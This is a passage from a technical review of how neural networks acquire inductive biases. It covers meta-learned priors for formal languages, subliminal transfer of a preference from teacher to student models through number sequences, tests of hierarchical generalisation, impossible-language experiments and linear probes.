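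The researchers first defined a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule. A small set of operations generates the rules. These operations join strings, choose between them, repeat them either at the end (AB, ABAB, ABABAB) or in the middle (AB, AABB, AAABBB), and coordinate two parts of a string. The prior gives high probability to languages that need few operations, so the target bias favours rules that are short when written with these operations.

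McCoy and Griffiths then sampled 25,000 languages from the prior and strings from each language. These samples carry the bias from the symbolic model to the network, because they are the only format the two share.

Finally, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) meta-learned from the samples. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. For each language, a copy of the network learned to predict the next symbol by training on between 1 and 20 batches of ten strings. The copy's errors on 1,000 further strings determined how the network's initial weights changed.

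The test used 56 languages that McCoy and Griffiths had kept out of meta-training. They gave the network between 1 and 10,000 strings of a language, then measured how many of its 25 most probable strings belonged to the language and how many of the language's 25 most probable strings it produced. The control network had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, but did not start from the meta-learned weights. They ran each condition 40 times. To reach a given score, the control needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which searches through explicit rules. The meta-trained network came close to matching the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

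When McCoy and Griffiths pooled the same 25,000 languages into one ordinary pretraining set, the network did substantially worse than with MAML, so exposure to formal languages does not explain the gain by itself. The comparison of 100 examples with about 20,000 comes from a 2020 proof of concept by McCoy and colleagues, which the later work extended with a structured prior and a test on real English.

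For the English test, both kinds of network learned from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The formal languages had used at most ten symbols, but the English text had 17,096 different words, so the researchers had to replace the meta-trained network's input and output layers with random ones. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts each next word better.

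| Training text | Hidden units | Standard start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| One half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The difference on the full text is tiny. A large body of text leaves little room for a bias to affect the result, and perplexity on similar text is a poor measure of how a learner handles cases its data don't cover. McCoy and Griffiths therefore tested recursion and priming, two phenomena that matched operations in their prior. In the recursion tests, a network should find "is blue" a likelier ending after "The book on the chair in the room" than after "The book was on the chair in the room". The meta-trained network kept its accuracy better as the phrases got longer in most of the twelve tests. It also showed stronger priming, the tendency to expect a sentence that has just occurred. On one set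 of sentence pairs, its advantage vanished once the researchers left out the recursion items (0.733 against 0.732). That pattern is better evidence for a specific bias than a general improvement would be.

### Which bias the weights received

The controlled comparison establishes that the initial weights made a difference, but it is less clear that they contain the bias McCoy and Griffiths defined. One reason for doubt is that the network and the Bayesian learner got similar scores from different priors. McCoy and Griffiths could not use Yang and Piantadosi's prior for distillation, because 94.4 per cent of the languages they sampled from it contained only one string, so they wrote a different prior.

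In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the procedure does not instil a prior. They take a prior to be a distribution over hypotheses that is part of the quantity being optimised and constrains the learner throughout learning. MAML only sets the initial weights and leaves the error measure unchanged. The dispute is partly about the word "prior", since initial weights can provide an inductive bias without being a prior in this sense. But Well and colleagues also found that the advantage depends on stopping training early. When there were 10 or 100 examples, McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. With 55 passes, error on the training strings kept falling while error on new strings rose, most visibly in languages where few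 of the test strings had occurred in training.

Their other objection is that the score covers only the 25 most frequent strings. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a learner has to count the A's and produce as many B's. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 A's, the meta-trained network got a perfect score. Yet it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's, and ended longer strings too early. Those longer strings have a total probability of (2/3)³⁸, about two in ten million, so the failure barely affects overall prediction. It matters for what the network represents, because a network that had learned the rule would not fail at 39 A's. In Dunbar's terms, the network has only an approximation to the grammar.

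The same test also partly supports the other side. A network trained on ten strings, none with more than four A's, was correct on strings with up to 51. Something in its initial weights must have helped it extend the pattern that far, unless an ordinary LSTM can do the same. Well and colleagues did not run one for comparison.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that the initial weights are useful because they contain a counter. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, sampled to favour either short or long grammars. If meta-learning passed on a preference for simplicity, the networks trained mostly on long grammars should have learned new languages less well, but Goodale and colleagues found no real difference. They then meta-trained networks on a single language, shuffling the symbols each time. A language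 that requires counting, such as ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC, could help as much as all 5,000. Languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise gave little or no benefit.

Goodale and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but unable to keep an unbounded count. Meta-training did not help them. This is indirect evidence that the LSTMs relied on a counter, and it also shows that initial weights can't give a network a mechanism that its architecture can't carry out. Goodale and colleagues used their own languages and their own measure of simplicity, so they haven't ruled out that McCoy and Griffiths's networks also contain some preference for short rules. Still, an experimenter who chooses the meta-training data knows what the data contained, but not necessarily what the network learned from it.

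### One bias in four architectures

McCoy and Griffiths had tried transformers too, and found that distillation worked less well for them than for LSTMs. Bencomo and colleagues studied this interaction between architecture and initial weights systematically. They meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: plain layered networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. Their method, Meta-SGD, extends MAML by learning a separate step size for every weight:

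θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇_θ E_train(θ)

Here α is a list as long as θ, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Some of the resulting bias is therefore in the learning rule, and the experiments do not separate it from the bias in the initial weights.

In the concept-learning task, objects varied in colour, shape, size and pattern, and the network had to infer a rule such as "striped and not red" from labelled examples. The idea comes from *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024), which applied distillation to rules of this kind. With five examples, the accuracies were as follows:

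| Architecture | Input | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered | Image | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional | Image | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | Image | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Transformer | Image | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Plain layered | Bits | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | Bits | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Transformer | Bits | 0.70 | 0.86 |

When training starts from random weights, the best and worst combinations of architecture and data format are about ten points apart. Meta-learning reduces the spread to less than four points and lifts every combination above the best one trained from random weights. So in this task, the starting weights and step sizes matter more than the architecture or the data format.

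The new rules here came from the same distribution as those in meta-training. Bencomo and colleagues also tested the networks on modular arithmetic, where the task is to infer a remainder function from noisy examples (with modulus 7, 23 gives 2). Networks meta-trained on odd moduli did fairly well on even ones, with mean squared errors between 0.8 and 2.5. Networks meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 failed on moduli from 21 to 40. Every error was above 50 and larger than that of a randomly initialised network after ten steps in the same condition. The worst case was an LSTM that received all 100 numbers as examples, with an error of 112.8, compared with 21.8 from random weights. In the plotted curves, an LSTM kept fitting functions that resembled the moduli it knew, although the examples clearly pointed to something else.

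Architecture also mattered more as the tasks moved away from the meta-training data. In the third task, the networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. The transformer's accuracy rose from 12 per cent with random initial weights to 90 per cent after meta-training on 30 alphabets, close to the convolutional network's 95 per cent. When meta-training included only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still reached 90 per cent, but the transformer fell to 55. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, but their own results suggest that a suitable architecture helps with learning far from past experience.

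### Subliminal learning

In meta-learning, experimenters search for weights with a useful bias. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that ordinary pretrained weights can also lead a network to learn a preference from apparently meaningless data. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences and asked it many times for its favourite animal. In one experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4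 per cent.

The number sequences contain no references to wolves. If the student still develops a preference for wolves, its weights before fine-tuning must link the two, so that a change that makes the teacher's numbers more likely also makes "wolf" more likely. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and they proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights matter.

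In a simple example, a network's one hidden unit computes wx and feeds two outputs, 2wx for the task of interest and 3wx for something irrelevant. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training on the task moves the teacher's w to 1.1, which also changes its irrelevant output from 3x to 3.3x. The student now learns to match only the irrelevant output, with the two outgoing weights held fixed. This moves its w to 1.1, so its task output becomes 2.2x, the same as the teacher's. If the student's irrelevant output were −3wx instead, matching the teacher would require w = −1.1, and the student's task output would be −2.2x.

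For the general case, suppose the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent from the shared initial weights θ₀ on some error E:

Δ_T = −ε ∇E(θ₀)

Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs the student will imitate. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ_T. If the student minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its own first step is

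Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's is never negative. Since the teacher's step followed the negative gradient of E, the student's step changes E by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ_T‖², which is zero or negative whatever inputs the student trains on. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, so the dot product no longer reduces to a square and can have either sign.

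The theorem doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. The change is zero if the imitated outputs don't depend on the weights that moved, and the argument covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the result holds over a full training run. The teacher had ten outputs trained to classify handwritten digits and three that were left untrained. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only the three untrained outputs, on images of pure noise. It then classified real digits with 55.3 per cent accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10. Its training steps reduced the digit error 78 per cent of the time, though they were nearly perpendicular to the direction that would have reduced it fastest. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component that helped with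 digits from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out the same case for networks with separate outputs on top of shared layers. The number of extra outputs limits how many independent directions of the teacher's change can reach the student. Random noise works better than structured images as training input because it exercises more of the shared layers.

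A student network that shares its teacher's initial weights can fail to pick up a hidden trait if the outputs it imitates depend too little on that trait. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the weights the teacher had before learning this confusion, and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Convolutional students picked up almost none of the confusion, while a narrow plain network picked up about 40 per cent of it. How much of a preference passes between networks thus depends on their architecture as well as their initial weights.

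### How much must language models share?

A teacher and student language model may start fine-tuning from the same pretrained model, which is the case the theorem describes, or they may share only the random weights that preceded pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these two cases in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They had to retrain some of the Pythia models because the public versions, which were supposed to have different initial weights, had the same ones.

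They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
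| Random initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

("Pretraining data" means the order of the texts for Pythia and the choice of texts for OLMo.)

Sharing the pretrained model has by far the largest effect in both families, as the theorem suggests. The random weights from before pretraining still make a difference afterwards in Pythia, but give no clear advantage in OLMo. The bottom row contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats a shared start as a requirement. However, the effects in that row are weak, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

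Some of the signal in the numbers lies in simple frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences still transmitted between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo.

The effect also depends on the details of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues trained students through LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction built from two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also shrank to 12.9 per cent when they removed the model's default instruction ("You are Qwen…") before asking about animals. Blank, Bhatia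 and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that plain stochastic gradient descent did not transmit preferences, and attributed transfer to learning rules that rescale the step for each weight. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent on all the weights, after raising the step size. Transfer therefore doesn't always require LoRA or a learning rule that rescales each weight's step, though the choice of learning rule and its settings clearly affects how much of a preference gets through.

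### Looking for the bias in the weights

In all the meta-learning experiments, the evidence for the bias comes from the networks' behaviour. McCoy and Griffiths, Bencomo and colleagues, and Well and colleagues measured how networks learned and generalised, but did not locate the bias in the meta-learned weights. Goodale and colleagues state that they did not look in the hidden layers for the counter they propose.

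Work on subliminal learning has examined the networks' internals more closely, but mostly after the student has acquired the preference through fine-tuning. At low ranks, Nief and colleagues could recover most of the effect from a single direction of the LoRA correction. Blank and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the student's activations in much the same direction as the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference. They could also predict, before any fine-tuning, which preferences would pass to a student. To do this, they added the shift produced by the instruction to the activations of the original model, which had not been given the instruction. The more this made the model favour the animal, the more the trained student usually favoured it too (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals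 in Qwen2.5). The test requires a list of candidate preferences, and because it relies on activations, it does not locate the link between numbers and animals in the initial weights.

McCoy and Griffiths have published 40 of their meta-trained networks, which differ only in the random numbers used during meta-training, and a 21-kilobyte program that generates all the data behind them. Anyone with a method for finding innate biases in weights could try it on these networks. If the networks contain a counter, it should show up as a unit, or a direction in the activations, whose value rises with each A and falls with each B, possibly before the network has trained on any particular language. If they instead have a preference for short rules, it need not correspond to any one component, and might be visible only in how the weights change during learning.

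## Tests of how networks generalise from ambiguous data

Researchers can measure a network's preferences without looking inside it, even when nobody has given it a known bias. They train it on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules disagree. The training data don't determine which rule applies in those cases, so the network's answers show which rule it favours.

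Forming English questions is the standard example of learning from ambiguous data. In Linzen's version, the linear rule (move the first auxiliary) turns "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", while the hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) turns it into "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" A network trained only on questions like "Can my walrus giggle?" has no direct evidence about which rule is right.

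### Early comparisons of architectures

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 recurrent networks in this way. Each network received a sentence followed by a marker for whether to repeat it or turn it into a question. Sentences like the longer walrus example appeared in training only with the repeat marker. If they had been absent altogether, a network could reasonably have learned that subjects never contain a clause.

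McCoy and colleagues compared three types of recurrent network (simple, GRU and LSTM), each with and without attention, which gives the network access to its intermediate states for every word of the input. Even the best architecture got only about 13 per cent of the new questions exactly right, so the researchers scored only the first word, the auxiliary that the network moved. GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary, and no other architecture did. LSTMs nearly always chose the first auxiliary. In a second version of the language, auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("does" or "do"), and this extra cue made all six architectures more likely to choose the main auxiliary.

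In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen separated two types of attention. Location-based attention selects a position before reading its content, while content-based attention uses the content to make the selection. The table shows how often the first word was the main auxiliary, as a median over 100 networks.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
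|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

None of these differences is obviously connected to trees. One cause seems to be that an LSTM can count word positions without limit, whereas a GRU's hidden values stay between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score with location-based attention rose from 0.05 to 0.43.

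A second task showed that the high scores did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). No network that read the words in sequence scored above 0.05, including those that had chosen the main auxiliary in questions. Only a model whose computation followed each sentence's correct parse tree preferred the hierarchical rule in both tasks (0.99 and 0.94). With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. The tree-based model could also learn the linear rules when the training data required them, so its behaviour on ambiguous data reflected a preference rather than an inability to learn those rules.

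Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on only four strings, such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the right answer is "b". A network could learn to give the middle symbol, which they count as the hierarchical rule, or the fifth symbol, which they count as the linear one. For "aabaa", the hierarchical rule gives "b" and the linear rule gives "a". They trained each type of network 100 times and counted the runs that followed one rule perfectly on new strings.

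| Network | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% |

Many runs followed neither rule perfectly, so the researchers added a finer measure called description length. They extended the training data with answers that followed one of the rules, a few at a time, and added up how unexpected each answer was to a network trained on the earlier ones:

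L = −Σₜ log pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ)

Here xₜ is a string, yₜ is the rule's answer, and pₜ₋₁ is the network's probability before it has seen that answer. The learner prefers the rule with the smaller L. Even LSTMs without attention leaned towards the hierarchical rule, with an L of 31.0 for the middle symbol and 61.8 for the fifth.

This contradicts the linear preference that McCoy and colleagues found in LSTMs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step. They used a dropout rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1, and at low rates their own networks also shifted to the linear rule. The tasks are also very different. A network could find the middle of a string by counting, without grouping anything into phrases, and LSTMs learned to count from a single example in another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks.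 A network whose answers fit the hierarchical rule therefore may not be finding them hierarchically.

### The training objective and the rest of the data

Later work looked beyond architecture. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, kept the question data the same and trained transformers with five different objectives, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce. Two of them use the same formula. If s₁, s₂, … are the words of a sentence, the marker and the words of the question, in order, the error is

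E = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

A language-modelling objective adds up this error over the whole sequence, whereas the sequence-to-sequence objective that McCoy and colleagues had used adds it up over only the output words.

Transformers trained on language modelling chose the main auxiliary in about 75 per cent of English questions, averaged over five runs, and also did well on four similar tasks. No other objective led to hierarchical generalisation on every task where the researchers tried it. GRUs showed the same contrast between objectives on English questions. The preference for hierarchical generalisation appeared well after the networks had mastered sentences like those in training. Futrell and Mahowald cite the language-modelling result as a case where a more realistic objective leads to the right generalisation instead of a linear heuristic.

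Changing the objective changes both the learning rule and what the network learns from, so this effect may not be only a bias in the learning rule. A language model has to predict the words of the sentences it repeats, and in some of these the verb agrees with its subject across an intervening clause, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". Such sentences don't directly show how to form questions, but they favour a grammar with nested phrases.

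Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how much those sentences matter. They kept the language-modelling objective and all the questions, varied only the sentences to repeat, and trained 50 networks on each version. No network learned the hierarchical rule when there were no sentences to repeat, or when every extra clause came at the end ("My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"). When the clause always interrupted the main one ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), the networks strongly favoured the rule. The language-modelling objective is therefore not enough to produce the hierarchical rule. It seems to help by letting the network use indirect evidence that a sequence-to-sequence learner can largely ignore.

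Data that are ambiguous about questions can still contain evidence about the language as a whole, which also limits what these tests can show. Ahuja and colleagues make a related argument using Bayes' rule. For one of their tasks, they wrote grammars with and without nested phrases, and scored each by its simplicity and how well it fitted the data. Transformers generalised hierarchically where the nested grammar scored higher, but not in a case where the other grammar did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the hierarchical rule can be simpler for a learner that has to account for every word.

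The variety of sentences also matters. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than five different tree shapes memorised those shapes, while networks trained on at least 50 reliably adopted a general rule. It may matter less whether the training text resembles what children hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that the text's developmental plausibility had no effect on the models' performance.

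Architecture can affect how networks generalise even with the same objective and data. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Parsers use stacks because an inner clause has to end before the outer one can resume. All the networks had about 200,000 parameters and were trained as language models. The best version, which could track many possible parses at once, produced the complete hierarchical question 32 per cent of the time. Earlier networks without parse trees had typically scored zero. On the tense task, every transformer still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun.

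The choice of score also affected DuSell and Cotterell's results. Their ordinary transformer favoured the hierarchical rule when scored only on the first word of the question, but the linear rule when scored on the whole question.

### Variation between runs

Networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data, can generalise in opposite ways. In 2020 experiments by McCoy and colleagues, simple recurrent networks with content-based attention had a median score of 0.64, with individual networks ranging from 0.17 to 0.90.

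Qin and colleagues found that every network got perfect scores on sentences like those in training. On the new questions, some networks settled on one rule during training, while others kept switching between the rules. Those that settled scored either 0 or 100 per cent, and training on the same mixture of both kinds of sentence produced some networks that scored 0 and others that scored 100. An average such as 75 per cent may therefore not match any individual network's score.

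In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets were also correctly nested, so a network could learn to check either property. The string "())(" separates the two, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is wrongly nested. One-layer networks never learned to check nesting, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and settings. Some one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings and judged them by their first bracket alone. They could not have done this on strings like those in training, where they were at least 99 per cent accurate. A test with two candidate rules can therefore miss a third that appears only on unfamiliar data.

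Large differences between networks can also stay hidden until the networks learn something new. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 transformers on geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining errors all lay within a 5 per cent band. They then fine-tuned every network to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On examples that mixed the two regions, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and pretraining error poorly predicted which networks would do well.

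In a single training run, the random seed can also determine whether a deliberately added bias appears to help or hurt. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), 3-billion-parameter models trained on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the effect on a standard grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the average gain on other tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9.

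### Shape, colour and texture

Ambiguous data can reveal preferences in vision too. If someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", the word could mean "triangle" or "blue thing". Young children tend to apply such names to other objects of the same shape, a preference known as the shape bias.

In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues found that image classifiers also matched new objects by shape more than by colour. The strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, although they classified ordinary photographs almost equally well.

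Robert Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether networks classify images by shape or by texture. The two usually agree in ordinary photographs, where a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so the researchers made images in which they conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on photographs, did so only about 22 per cent of the time. The same architecture reached about 81 per cent after training on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings, so the architecture alone did not determine the preference for texture. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and colleagues traced part of this preference to the common training technique of cropping images at random, which makes networks rely more on texture.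 Blurring the training images and distorting their colours had the opposite effect.

Ritter's result and Geirhos's are compatible, because a network can prefer shape to colour and also prefer texture to shape. Each test measures a preference only between the features it compares.

Children also seem to learn a more general principle, that objects are usually named by their shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tested for this in small transformers trained on text about invented objects, where shape defined each category. The networks could retrieve the individual examples they had learned but did not infer the general principle.

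### Impossible languages

Researchers can also look for a bias by comparing how easily networks learn different languages. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models can tell us little about human language because they learn "impossible" languages, which no human could acquire naturally, as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by training GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others put the marker for a verb's number a fixed distance after the verb, which requires counting. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions.

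Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the impossible languages that were hard for the models to learn were simply more complex or more random, and that the models learned several others easily. The point about randomness is strong, since no learner can predict the order of words in a random shuffle, whatever its biases. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their counting rules with rules based on phrases. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show a preference for hierarchy.

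Researchers also disagree about which languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the languages arbitrary. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) counts a language as impossible only if it violates innate biases specific to language. Under this definition, a version of English that repeats every sentence four times isn't impossible just because it doesn't exist.

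The result can also depend on the amount of data. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compared ordinary English with two altered versions, one that reversed each sentence and one whose negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. The table gives GPT-2 small's error on each altered version, divided by its error on ordinary English.

| Training text | Odd/even negation | Reversed |
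|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | 1.96 | 2.19 |
| BabyLM, a larger collection | 0.97 | 1.26 |

On the larger dataset, the odd/even rule caused no extra difficulty, although no known language has such a rule. These experiments reveal biases, but they may be biases towards predictable text or useful information in nearby words. Kallini and colleagues also note that they tested only one architecture and derived all their languages from English.

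### What behaviour leaves open

A network that follows the hierarchical rule may also contain a subnetwork that follows the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it chose the main auxiliary only 30 per cent of the time, and removed some of its attention heads without changing the other weights. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule, and removing a different set left one that always followed the linear rule. Both subnetworks could still be found for most of the rest of training, even as the full network became more hierarchical. Removing heads from untrained networks produced neither subnetwork, and the method did not find the linear one when the training data included examples that ruled out the linear rule.

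A network that gives a linear answer may still have hierarchical information. In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues could identify the main auxiliary from the internal states of networks that nearly always moved the first auxiliary.

Two networks can also produce similar outputs but learn differently from further training. Yang and Park trained poorly generalising networks to imitate the predictions of one that generalised well. This raised their agreement with the good network on the most likely next symbol from 81 per cent to between 83 and 84 per cent, but their accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 0.07. When Yang and Park instead made the imitators' activations resemble the good network's, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 in one case and 0.27 in the other.

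With pretrained models, it is again hard to tell a bias from something already learned. In 2022, Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary text gave sequence-to-sequence models a hierarchical preference that the same kinds of model lacked without pretraining. But ordinary text contains many complex questions that could have taught them the rule.

One way around this is to control the pretraining data. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained GPT-2-sized models on one language and then on English text that left the rule for verb agreement ambiguous. The first-language text either included or left out sentences that supported the hierarchical rule. The table shows accuracy on English agreement, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

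| First language | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The difference between the two columns, which measures what the earlier evidence contributed, is small. It nearly vanished when the two stages shared no vocabulary. Even with English in both stages, giving every word a new code in the second stage cut the gain from 5.5 points to 0.8. Most of what the models carried over was therefore tied to particular words. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept most of the weights fixed during the second stage, so a model that adjusts all its weights might behave differently.

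Their experiment changes one factor and holds the others constant, as Ahuja and colleagues did with the objective and Qin and colleagues did with the data. This can show that a factor matters, but the size and even the direction of its effect may depend on what the researchers held constant. For example, switching from location-based to content-based attention made simple recurrent networks generalise more hierarchically and GRUs less so. In the bracket task, weight decay, part of the learning rule that keeps weights small, favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones.

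The two parts of a random seed can also interact. Yang and Park combined the initial weights from each of ten of their pretraining runs with the data orders from the other nine. A run's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights would do with other data orders nor how well its data order would do with other initial weights, so a network's success in the original runs could not be attributed to its initial weights alone.

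## Reading activation vectors: probes, similarity measures and sparse autoencoders

Behavioural tests can miss information that a network has but doesn't use in its answers, so researchers also record its activations as it runs. The methods for reading these activations differ in what researchers have to know beforehand. A probe needs labels for a chosen property, and a tensor-product analysis needs a proposed structure. Similarity measures and sparse autoencoders need neither, but they pick up some features much more readily than others.

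### Probes

A linear probe takes the vector h of activations that a network computes for an input, and returns a probability for each possible value of a property, such as "noun" or "verb" for a word:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The experimenter runs the network on many labelled inputs, leaves its weights alone, and adjusts only W and b to minimise

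L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label for input i. The result of interest is the probe's accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a linear function can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to read it.

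Probes can distinguish algorithms that behave alike. For example, they can distinguish the exclusive-or networks A and B because the networks' hidden units preserve different information about the inputs.

A probe can successfully read a property that the network did not learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read one of a network's inputs from its second-to-last layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy before any training, because even random weights pass some information along. Finding out what training added therefore requires probing the same network at its initial weights too.

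A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the property. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the right answer from about 50 candidates. The researchers trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where the model had answered wrongly. In one condition, the probe found the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing, so the model's activations often contained the right answer even though it gave a different one.

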